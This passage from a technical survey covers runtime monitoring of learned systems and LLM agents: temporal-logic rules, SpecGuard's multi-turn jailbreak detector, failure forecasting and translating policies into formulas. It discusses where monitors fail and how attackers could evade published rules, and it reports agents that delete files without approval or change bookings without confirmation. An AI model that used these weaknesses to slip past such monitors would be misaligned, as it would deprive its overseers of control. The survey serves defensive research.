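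Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) uses distance to define the propositions themselves. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) starts from an encoder, a learned model that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Ideally, similar observations have embeddings that lie close together. An engineer chooses reference observations, for example several images of a person in front of the car. The proposition is then true at time t if

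min ‖zₜ − g‖ ≤ ε, taken over all g in G,

where zₜ is the embedding of the current observation, G is the set of reference embeddings and ε is a threshold. ETL also allows other distance measures and other ways of combining the distances.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the references are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the threshold ε is 0.6. A frame with the embedding (1.3, 0.4) is 0.5 away from the first reference and about 2.1 away from the second. The smaller distance is below ε, so *pedestrian* is true. The monitor computes this truth value for every frame and evaluates the temporal formula as usual.

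Engineers can therefore define a proposition from examples without training a separate classifier for it. But the definition's accuracy depends on the encoder. If the encoder places all night scenes close together, an empty road at night may count as "pedestrian ahead". A smaller ε would prevent this, but the monitor would miss pedestrians who don't closely resemble any reference. Engineers can choose ε using labelled examples, and conformal prediction can bound some kinds of error if later observations resemble those examples.

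### Conversations as traces

*Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations* (2026), by Klaus Havelund, Itay Cohen, Moran Omer and Doron Peled, introduced TemporalGuard, a framework for checking conversations with language models. Havelund had co-organised the first Workshop on Runtime Verification in 2001. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, TemporalGuard treats a conversation as an execution trace, maps its messages to atomic propositions, and checks past-time LTL policies over the resulting trace. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as enforcing constraints on the conversation up to the moment of the check.

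Suppose an assistant that can delete files for a user has the rule G(delete → (¬withdraw S approve)). The user writes that the old invoices can go, and later asks the assistant to hold off until Friday. A framework of this kind should map the first message to *approve* and the second to *withdraw*. If the assistant deletes the invoices on Wednesday, it breaks the rule. But if the recogniser doesn't treat "hold off until Friday" as a withdrawal, the monitor treats the approval as still in force and reports no violation.

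Past-time operators can make a single mistake last. Suppose the recogniser wrongly detects an approval in 5% of unrelated messages, with independent errors. After 20 such messages, the chance that it has recorded at least one approval nobody gave is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After a false approval, the monitor accepts every deletion until it detects a withdrawal.

False detections caused false alarms in the pedestrian rule, but here they make the monitor miss violations. A developer therefore needs to know how often the recogniser wrongly detects each proposition and how often it misses it, rather than a single accuracy figure. It would be safer to accept only clear statements as *approve* but treat even a vague objection as *withdraw*.

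*SoK* points out that past-time LTL has no arithmetic, so it can't directly express a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window. A stream language or a first-order temporal logic with aggregation can. Someone would still have to label a sample of messages to establish which detections were false.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates of a similar monitor on whole conversations. The monitor looks for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model give harmful help), especially those spread over several turns. It has 15 propositions, such as "the user states a harmful objective" and "the reply effectively refuses". Li and colleagues excluded propositions such as "the reply is unsafe", because a rule built on one would only repeat a classifier's verdict.

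SpecGuard's recogniser is not a learned model. It consists of 52 text matchers that look for words, phrases and structures such as numbered steps, and six more that connect evidence across turns. Ten rules describe forbidden patterns, so the monitor raises an alarm when a conversation satisfies one of them. In simplified notation, one rule is

F(harmful_objective ∧ X(continuation ∧ detailed_help ∧ ¬refusal)).

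It covers the case where a user states a harmful objective, asks the model to continue in the next turn, and receives detailed help. Li and colleagues tested SpecGuard on three benchmarks using the same rules for each.

| Benchmark | Conversations | Harmful ones detected | False alarms on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% |
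| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% |

In SafeMTData, "harmful" includes attacks that the model eventually refused. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran four learned guard models that classified each turn separately. On the English SafeDialBench, these models raised false alarms on at most 1.8% of non-harmful conversations but detected less than half of the harmful ones.

More than half of the conversations in each benchmark are harmful, a higher share than is likely in normal use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the English error rates apply. Among 100,000 conversations, SpecGuard would detect 97 of the 100 jailbreaks and raise about 10,700 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine.

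The temporal rules cause few of these false alarms. There were about 175 on the English benchmark, and all but 14 also occurred when Li and colleagues used only the four single-turn rules. Adding the six rules that connect two turns caused those 14 and detected another 172 harmful conversations. The other false alarms must come from the matchers or from what the single-turn rules count as a violation.

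Li and colleagues also prove that SpecGuard's automata evaluate the rules exactly on whatever propositions the matchers produce, whether or not those are correct. They acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers evade them, for instance by using phrases that no matcher covers. Tool calls are easier to recognise than free text because they are already structured, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that keywords are often enough to classify them.

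### Shared faults

A monitor that relies on a learned recogniser may have the same faults as the system it checks. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) argues for combining runtime verification with language models, but acknowledges that these models, though good at recognising patterns, are error-prone and lack formal guarantees.

How much this matters depends on whether the recogniser and the system fail in the same cases. Suppose a car's network misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, and the monitor's recogniser also misses 500. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the recogniser misses about 25 of the pedestrians that the car missed, so the monitor can detect the other 475. But if both networks were trained on similar images, both may fail on people in dark clothes at night. The recogniser might then miss 400 of the car's 500, plus 100 others. It would still recognise 95% of all pedestrians,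 but only 20% of those the car missed. The blocked pitot tubes in the Copilot tests likewise caused errors in several processors at once.

A recogniser has a much narrower task than the system being monitored. It only has to determine one fact about one moment, such as whether a message contains an approval, and engineers can test it separately on labelled examples. The work of Alamdari and colleagues supports giving a model this narrower task. In their method, a language model labels the events and an LTL algorithm checks the pattern they form. Even small labelling models used this way matched or outperformed the most advanced language models judging the whole record.

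Their controlled experiments suggest why. Language models that had to check temporal patterns themselves became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules and propositions grew. An LTL monitor checks the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice in the same way whether the payment comes the next day or months later.

These results show that labelling single events is easier than judging a long record, but they don't show that the labelling model and the monitored agent make different mistakes. If both are language models, the same message might mislead both. Engineers would have to test the recogniser on cases where the monitored system failed, because the 95% in the pedestrian example hides the 20%. They can also give the monitor a different source of data, such as radar in addition to a camera, much as the RTLola monitor compared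 a GPS receiver with motion sensors.

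## Predicting a violation before it happens

Even with a perfect recogniser, a monitor for the rule "the car never hits a pedestrian" cannot give a verdict until the collision, so it has to forecast the collision to warn earlier.

A verdict follows from the trace and the rule alone. Even the early warning about the bank's two conflicting rules was a verdict, because it held for every possible continuation of the case. A forecast such as "this customer will probably cancel" also depends on a model of how customers behave, and it can be wrong even if the log is complete and the rule is correct.

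The Simplex monitor also looked ahead, but it assumed the worst case and needed only limits on the car's acceleration and braking. Developers rarely have such limits for a learned component. An LLM agent with access to a deletion tool could delete a file at any step, so a worst-case monitor would raise an alarm at every step. Developers also can't predict the agent's next action from its code, because its behaviour comes from training. But they have recordings of past runs, which they can use to estimate how often a situation like the current one led to a violation.

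### Robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a temporal logic for quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. Its atomic propositions are comparisons such as d ≥ 5, and its temporal operators can have time limits. An STL formula is true or false on each trace, and it also has a robustness, a number that measures how far the trace is from violating the formula or how badly it violates it.

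Suppose a car must stay at least 5 metres from the car ahead for the next four seconds, written G[0,4s] (d ≥ 5). The margin at each moment is d − 5. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is

ρ = min (dₜ − 5), taken over all t from 0 to 4.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in drive A (m) | 14 | 11 | 8 | 6.5 | 9 | |
| Margin in drive A (m) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
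| Distance in drive B (m) | 14 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 | |
| Margin in drive B (m) | 9 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Drive A satisfies the rule with 1.5 metres to spare, and drive B violates it by 1 metre. For other formulas, "and" also takes the smallest value, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign.

Robustness is harder to interpret when a rule combines different units. If a car has margins of 3 metres in distance and 9 kilometres per hour in speed, the robustness is the smaller number, 3, which comes from the distance. If speed is measured in metres per second instead, its margin is 2.5, so the robustness now comes from the speed, although the drive is the same.

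Up to second 2, drive B has kept a margin of at least 1 metre, but this covers only the distances already measured. Forecasting a violation requires predicting the remaining distances and estimating how reliable that prediction is.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to bound the next error. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applied it to monitors, with tests on a simulated F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a survey that explains the method.

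For the distance rule, engineers first train a model, often a recurrent neural network, to predict the rest of a drive from its beginning. They then test it on recorded drives that they did not use for training, say 19 of them. For each drive, the model predicts everything after second 2, and the engineers subtract the robustness of the real drive from that of the predicted one. A positive difference means the prediction was too optimistic.

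Next they sort the K differences and choose a permitted failure probability δ. The bound C is the difference at position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, counting from the smallest. With 19 drives and δ = 0.1, this is position 18. If the 18th difference is 2.0 metres, C is 2.0. For a new drive with predicted robustness ρ̂ and true robustness ρ, the guarantee is

P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the model predicts a robustness of 3.5 metres, the true value is at least 1.5 metres with a probability of at least 90%, so the monitor can forecast that the rule will hold. If the model predicts 1.5 metres, the lower bound is −0.5 metres. The monitor then can't forecast that the rule will hold, but the negative bound doesn't show that a violation is likely.

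The proof works by ranking the errors from smallest to largest. If the new drive comes from the same source as the 19 recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, so it is among the 18 smallest with a probability of at least 18/20. This holds however poor the predictor is, but a poor one makes C larger and the forecasts less useful.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all drives. If it rains on 8% of them, the bound could fail on every rainy drive and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to a single forecast made at one chosen moment, so if a monitor makes a new forecast every second, the chance that every bound holds may be below 90%.

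In their F-16 example, Lindemann and colleagues required the aircraft to stay above 100 feet, and to fly no faster than 650 feet per second whenever it was below 300 feet. The monitor made its forecast at time 80 of 150, using 700 calibration flights to set a bound meant to hold 95% of the time. The bound held in 93.4% of trials. A second version of the method first bounds the error of each predicted state, so it can show which part of the rule is at risk. Its bounds were looser and held much more often than the 95% target required.

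### When the system changes

The guarantee depends on the new trace resembling the calibration traces, and small changes can break it. In another test, Lindemann and colleagues lowered the average starting altitude from 1,000 to 998 feet and raised the average starting speed from 650 to 651 feet per second. The ordinary method then missed its 80% target. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues got the same result in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) when they raised the standard deviation of the altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet.

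Both teams restored the guarantee by assuming a limit ε on how much the distribution can change. One measure of this change is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. Zhao and colleagues used a limit of 0.142. To guarantee a bound for at least 80% of new traces, the monitor must then calibrate for 94.2% of the old ones, plus a small correction for the number of traces. In general, guaranteeing a bound for a fraction 1 − δ of new traces requires calibrating for 1 − δ + ε. If ε is as large as δ, this reaches 100% and the method gives no finite bound, so a monitor with a limit of 0.142 could not guarantee 90%.

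When a company replaces the language model behind an agent, the calibration traces describe the old agent. A new system prompt, a new tool or a different group of users can also make the traces out of date. The company could keep using them if it knew a limit on how much the agent's behavior had changed, but estimating that limit would normally require running the new agent, and the company could then recalibrate with the new traces. The F-16 tests changed the noise and the starting conditions but not the controller, so they are weak evidence about a model update. A monitor that only gives verdicts doesn't have this problem, because a deletion without approval violates the rule whichever model the agent uses.

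Acting on a forecast can also invalidate it. If the monitor warns an agent and the agent changes course, the rest of the trace no longer resembles the unmonitored runs used for calibration.

### Forecasts in business processes

Business-process researchers were predicting violations years before anyone did so for LLM agents. *Predictive Monitoring of Business Processes* (Maggi et al., 2013) used completed cases to predict whether a running case would satisfy a rule.

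Suppose the bank has just approved a loan and wants to know whether a payout will follow. The monitor searches the log for past cases that began with a similar sequence of activities. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. In *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (Teinemaa, Dumas and colleagues, 2017), the monitor uses at least 30 such cases. It labels each one by whether the finished case satisfied the rule, then trains a decision tree on data such as the loan amount and the applicant's income. If the running case falls into a branch where 18 of 20 past cases ended in a payout, the monitor forecasts a payout with a probability of 90%, although the verdict under the rule is still "temporarily violated".

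Di Francescomarino, Dumas and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering-Based Predictive Process Monitoring*, tested this method on the Dutch hospital log that Ly and colleagues had also used. They built the forecasts from the earliest 80% of cases, then replayed the rest to test forecasts for four LTL rules about which medical tests a patient receives. The monitor made a forecast only if enough past cases supported it.

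Depending on the rule, between 81% and 94% of the monitor's forecasts were correct, but it made no forecast for 36% to 60% of cases. The rule with the lowest accuracy also had the most cases without a forecast, so the monitor correctly predicted the outcome of only about a third of all cases for that rule. For the rule with 94% accuracy, always guessing the more common outcome would already be right about 78% of the time, at least in the version of the log that Teinemaa and colleagues describe.

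The method was also slow, taking about 25 seconds to three minutes per forecast, because it trained a new tree each time. Di Francescomarino and colleagues therefore grouped the past cases and trained a classifier for each group in advance. Preparation took up to 47 minutes in one variant, but each forecast then took about 10 milliseconds. With suitable settings, this variant was 85% to 93% accurate and left fewer than a quarter of cases without a forecast.

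Teinemaa and colleagues point out that such evaluations can include predictions made after the outcome is settled. If a rule requires that a certain test eventually take place, for example, a prediction made after the test only repeats a known result. In their own benchmark, they cut such cases off just before the deciding event.

### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) forecasts violations by learning a probabilistic model of an agent's behaviour. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot goes to fetch a parcel while water is boiling, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but the risk that it will is growing.

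An engineer first chooses the propositions that matter, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of truth values is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the recorded traces move from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. It can add 1 to the count of every physically possible transition, so that one missing from the traces doesn't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of the next state depend only on the current one.

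Suppose that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on next turns the stove off with a probability of 0.7 and leaves with a probability of 0.3. Once it has left, it returns in time with a probability of 0.8 and stays away too long with a probability of 0.2. Let a be the probability of an eventual violation from the kitchen, and b the probability once the robot has left. If the task ends when the stove is off, then

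a = 0.3b and b = 0.2 + 0.8a,

which gives a ≈ 0.08 and b ≈ 0.26. The probability of remaining safe is 92% in the kitchen and 74% outside it. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ, so with θ = 0.9 it would intervene as soon as the robot left.

Wang and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model. They learned each Markov chain from 30 traces. The table shows average warning times in seven scenarios that ended in a violation, and false alarms on safe drives from six others.

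| Threshold θ | False alarms on safe drives | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its length is not evidence of accurate prediction. At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. In one of the two collision scenarios, the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels about 7 metres in that time, and the car in the Simplex example needed 40 metres to stop.

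Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, which forecasts violations from robustness values. REDriver usually warned later, which they attribute to those values mixing different units. But they compared only warning times, so REDriver may also have raised fewer false alarms than ProbGuard did at its stricter settings.

The second test used a simulated household robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini. ProbGuard either stopped a risky run or added a warning to the agent's prompt. The table's last two columns give the reductions relative to the unmonitored agent.

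| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Fewer unsafe | Fewer completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so the completed runs were apparently the safe ones. The last column is therefore a rough false-alarm rate for the stopping monitor. At θ = 0.9, the monitor prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also stopped about four in five runs that would have completed safely. Warning the agent instead of stopping it was a better compromise because a false alarm didn't end the run.

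The probabilities are uncertain. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating them to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 traces for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks, where they also used 30 traces. They acknowledge that the Markov assumption can fail too. A robot that has forgotten the stove twice is in the same state as one that has always come back to it, unless the engineer adds a proposition to distinguish them. ProbGuard doesn't update its Markov chain during operation, so a new language model would require new traces.

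### Forecasting failure from agent traces

Other monitors for agents forecast whether the agent will fail at its task, rather than whether it will break a rule. An agent that can't find the right flight has failed without breaking a rule, and one that deletes files without approval may still complete its task.

Early warnings are hard to give because most failed runs look normal for a long time. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs from five benchmarks and asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns got a high rating. The first highly rated turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the run, depending on the benchmark. The models rated the turns in hindsight, so a monitor that reads the run as it happens may take even longer to recognise the problem.

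Developers also have to decide which steps to label as failing in the monitor's training data. If they label every step of a failed run, the monitor learns to predict failure from opening steps that also occur in successful runs. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to find the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and labels only the steps from that error onward as failing. On 150 runs checked by people, the model placed this error within one step of where they did 80% of the time.

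Their monitor looks for signs such as repeated actions, loops and error messages, and also asks the agent the same question several times to see whether its answers agree. They measured how often the monitor assigned a higher risk to a failing stretch than to a sound one, where guessing would score 50%. On one benchmark, it scored 65% for agents running on GPT-5.2 and 84% for agents on the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B. How well a forecast works therefore depends on the agent's model, which is another reason to test the monitor again after an update.

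*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned forecast with a deterministic finite automaton. It converts messages, tool calls and feedback into a set of learned events, and a small recurrent network uses these to estimate the risk of failure within a given horizon. The automaton then groups the histories into paths labelled with their risk. Developers can replay a path to see what preceded a warning and run the automaton alongside monitors for explicit rules.

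PrefixGuard beat the strongest competing method in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon that Huang and colleagues tested. Its average gains were between 12.0 and 21.9 percentage points in the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures that trigger an alarm. The area summarises both over all possible thresholds, so it shows that PrefixGuard ranks risky runs better but not how many false alarms it would raise at a particular threshold. It therefore can't be compared directly with ProbGuard's 0% at θ = 0.3.

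*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses no neural network. It extracts a small finite-state machine from positive examples alone, in milliseconds and with no settings to tune, and uses it to predict the agent's next step, predict failure and stop runs early. The machine is a directly-follows graph, which records which steps have immediately followed which others. Business-process researchers had already used the same structure for forecasting. Teinemaa and colleagues note that it becomes a Markov chain when each arrow is given a probability.

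In the simplest directly-follows graph, the state is just the latest step, so earlier steps don't affect what can come next. Suppose the file server's agent has two successful runs on record: *request, approve, list, delete* and *request, list*. The graph then contains an arrow from *request* to *list* and another from *list* to *delete*. A new run of *request, list, delete* follows only known arrows and looks normal, although nobody approved the deletion. The one-bit monitor for the deletion rule would report a violation.

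## Writing rules for behaviour that was learned

The one-bit monitor reports the unapproved deletion because someone wrote a rule that deletions need approval. Nobody has written such a rule for much of what learned components do. For example, a monitor that checked a pedestrian recogniser against a rule would need the same definition of a pedestrian that developers couldn't write in code.

How hard it is to write a rule depends on the behaviour. Approval requirements and operating procedures already exist in writing, so someone only has to turn them into formulas. Misleading or harmful advice is harder, because people can often recognise it when they read it but can't state a rule that separates it from good advice. There are also failures nobody has thought of yet, and for these a monitor's designer has neither a written rule nor people's judgement to start from.

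### Policies that already exist in writing

Many written policies have a simple form. *Agentproof* (2026) tests a small temporal language on 15 safety policies. One, for example, requires an agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. Each policy fits one of seven basic patterns, and none needs nested temporal operators. However, the policies were devised to test the language, so the fit is weak evidence about policies in general.

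*PROBE* (2026) uses 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking assistant. Ordinary code can check 16 of them, including limits on passenger numbers and a rule that prices must be in US dollars. The other four require judging text, for example whether a reply reveals internal pricing or whether the user explicitly confirmed a change.

*Soteria* (2026) reports that writing the formulas took only a few hours for each of three benchmarks for tool-using agents, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the generated output. But a later audit of the results found that some rules were wrongly encoded and others were missing, so the formulas still needed revision.

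### From English to a formula

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that temporal logic has become the dominant specification language in research on verifying LLM agents. Few people who write company policies know temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate the policies into it.

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) divides the translation into three steps. Its example is "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." Lifting replaces the two actions with placeholders, p₁ and p₂. Translation turns "p₁ and then p₂" into F(p₁ ∧ F p₂). Grounding connects each placeholder to something the system can record, so p₂ becomes deliver(backpack, loading_dock).

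A benchmark from the same group, *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), tests each step separately. It distinguishes formulas with the wrong temporal structure from those that have the right structure but a placeholder that refers to the wrong action or object. The table compares GinSign with Lang2LTL, an earlier system that also grounds its formulas.

| Setting | Lang2LTL, structure correct | Lang2LTL, grounding also correct | GinSign, structure correct | GinSign, grounding also correct |
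|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic lights | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| search and rescue | 100% | 59.0% | 100% | 93.4% |
| warehouse | 100% | 38.8% | 100% | 95.0% |

Both systems get the structure right every time, so all their errors are in grounding. The warehouse is the hardest setting because its sentences often call an item by a different name from the one in the system. GinSign had trained on all three settings. When English and colleagues left one out of training, GinSign's combined precision and recall score for identifying objects in that setting fell to between 61% and 73%.

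The perfect scores for structure also reflect the benchmark, which contains only 43 sentence templates. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) built a harder test from 897 randomly generated formulas. Fixed rules turned each formula into English, and three language models paraphrased the result. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula 69% of the time and GPT-5.5 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and some nest nine temporal operators, far more than a typical policy. These figures therefore probably understate accuracy on real rules.

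Some of the failures came from the English paraphrases rather than the translation. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases in the benchmark, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six language models translate 15 requirements from real software documents, with each model translating each requirement five times. About three quarters of the 450 formulas were correct. The most common faults were omitted parts of the requirement (32 cases), badly formulated propositions (29), and formulas that could be true even when the system violated the requirement (23). The last fault is especially dangerous in a monitor because it makes the monitor miss violations.

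One requirement permitted a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17% of its translations were correct. A typical wrong formula was

G((automatic ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X override_permitted),

where e and h are the special conditions. It says that the system permits an override in normal operation but imposes nothing when e or h is true. A system that permits overrides under every condition would satisfy it. The same mistake would turn "no deletions during an audit freeze" into a rule about what happens outside a freeze.

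Translating requirements into signal temporal logic also introduces numerical errors. According to *ReasonSTL* (2026), 35% of GPT-5.4's incorrect translations contained a numerical or unit-conversion error. In 40%, the model added an unwarranted operator, for example by treating "rises above" as a separate event when the text only described a threshold.

### One sentence, two formulas

Even a perfect translator can't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. Suppose an airline tells its agent to "obtain the customer's confirmation before changing a booking". The agent proposes a later flight and an extra bag, the customer says yes once, and the agent makes both changes. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the rule is

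G(change → O confirm).

If every change needs its own confirmation, it is

G(change → Y(¬change S confirm)),

which means that the customer has confirmed and the agent has made no other change since.

| n | Event | O confirm | ¬change S confirm | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | confirm | 1 | 1 | true | true |
| 2 | change (flight) | 1 | 0 | true | true |
| 3 | change (bag) | 1 | 0 | true | false |

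The operator Y makes the second rule use the fourth column's value from the previous row. That value is 1 at the flight change and 0 at the bag change, so only the second rule reports a violation.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured the effect of this ambiguity on an agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In the airline tasks, the agent made 353 calls that changed data. Of these, 66.3% violated the policy if every change needs its own confirmation, compared with 36.8% if one confirmation covers all the changes the agent has announced. About 100 calls were therefore violations under the first reading but not the second.

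A translator could help by returning both formulas so the airline can choose the one it meant. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tests this on deliberately ambiguous sentences about what groups of agents can achieve. Models often merged the two readings into one formula or gave a formula for only one.

### Compiling a whole policy

The NOMOS system turns a policy document into rules for tool calls. A language model proposes rules for each clause five times, and the system keeps those that appear in most runs. Each rule either forbids a call while some condition holds or blocks it until a condition holds. The conditions come from a fixed list that a person prepared, so ordinary code can check the proposed rules for structural defects.

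Such defects affected 29 of 79 proposed rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. The retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool.

A rule can also be well formed but mean the opposite of the policy clause it was compiled from. A telecom company's policy said to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues detected this by replaying the rule on recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

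They measured violations by checking the agent's calls against a separate set of hand-written rules. With the compiled rules in force, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of data-changing calls for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent also made only a third as many such calls, because the system refused many of its attempts.

Of the retailer's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses that the compiled rules didn't cover. The hand-written rules had also handled these clauses inadequately at first. Correcting the hand-written rules raised the measured violation rate under the compiled rules from 3.3% to 6.9%, so the earlier measurement had missed about half the violations.

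Yu and colleagues contrast their method with that of Winston and colleagues, who use a language model under human guidance to translate policies into constraints for an SMT solver. An SMT solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. Suppose refunds above €500 need a manager's approval and an agent tries to refund €620 without it. The solver finds that the call is inconsistent with the policy. This method has to run the solver at every tool call, whereas NOMOS only looks up conditions. Neither method can check whether the constraint matches what the company meant.

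Compiled rules can also treat missing information as settled. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a checklist for phone support in which the step "enable roaming" became "roaming is enabled or the user is not travelling". The second part looked true even though nobody had asked the user. Telling the compiler not to rule out a condition that nobody has discussed fixed this by adding a step for asking. The same distinction between "false" and "unknown" matters for incomplete logs.

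### Contracts and clauses with several parts

Some procedures depend on other systems. An agent can't issue a refund if the payment service is down, and a monitor that checks only for the refund would report a violation by the agent. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which splits a rule into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. Both are LTLf formulas over the agent's tool calls.

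For refunds, the assumption could be that the payment service never reports an outage, G ¬outage, and the guarantee could be that every refund request is eventually followed by a refund, G(refund_request → F refund). The monitor evaluates each part with the four verdicts used for business processes. After a refund request, the contract is "active", meaning that neither part has permanently failed, although the agent may still owe a refund. If the service then reports an outage, the assumption has failed and the missing refund doesn't count against the agent. The choice of assumption therefore matters, because one that is too strict would excuse the agent from almost everything.

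A single clause may also combine several kinds of condition. For example, a clause might let a hospital robot hand over medicine only on the patient's ward, only after a nurse has approved it, and only with a message that doesn't mention the diagnosis. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes compiling such a clause into a triple ⟨φ_S, φ_T, φ_Σ⟩, with a spatial, a temporal and a textual part. All three parts refer to the same stream of events, so the monitor can combine their verdicts on each event. A component between the agent's planner and its tools records the events, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

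In this framework, a spatial proposition about an object is false if the object's location is unknown. Whether this is cautious depends on how the rule is worded. If the robot's location is missing, "the robot is on the ward" and "the robot is outside the ward" are both false. A rule that requires the first therefore produces a violation, but a rule that forbids the second does not.

### Rules that experts write for a model's answers

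Tool calls have names and arguments, but an answer in plain text has neither. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, let experts write rules about such answers without training in formal methods. An expert describes each predicate in ordinary English and connects the predicates with simple implications. One of their examples comes from Singapore's railway regulations:

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x).

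A language model reads the text, identifies the people or objects in it, and marks each predicate as true, false or unknown. RvLLM inserts these values into the rules and derives what follows. If a conclusion contradicts something already established, RvLLM reports an error. If the conclusion is new, RvLLM queries the monitored model about it and compares the answers.

Suppose a model's output states that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. An expert has supplied the rule that multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number preserves it. RvLLM multiplies both sides by 10, derives that 151.2 is greater than 152, and queries the model on whether this is true. If the answer is no, it contradicts the model's original output. RvLLM finds the error with no arithmetic beyond the multiplication.

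A researcher spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 rules in the railway regulations. Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 language models on 304 short scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. GPT-4.1 detected 57.7% of the violations by itself and 81.1% with RvLLM. Across all models, the gains ranged from 16 to 50 percentage points. The combined system counted a violation if either the model or RvLLM found one, so it could never detect fewer than the model alone. Only 24 scenarios were free of violations, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms.

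Because the predicates have English descriptions, an expert could define one called Misleading(x). But a rule using it would only repeat the language model's judgement, which is why SpecGuard has no such propositions. Rules for parts of the judgement would be more useful, such as a rule that any answer recommending a fund must state its fees. This would catch an answer that misleads an investor by omitting the fees, but not one that states them correctly and exaggerates the returns.

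### Rules mined from past behaviour

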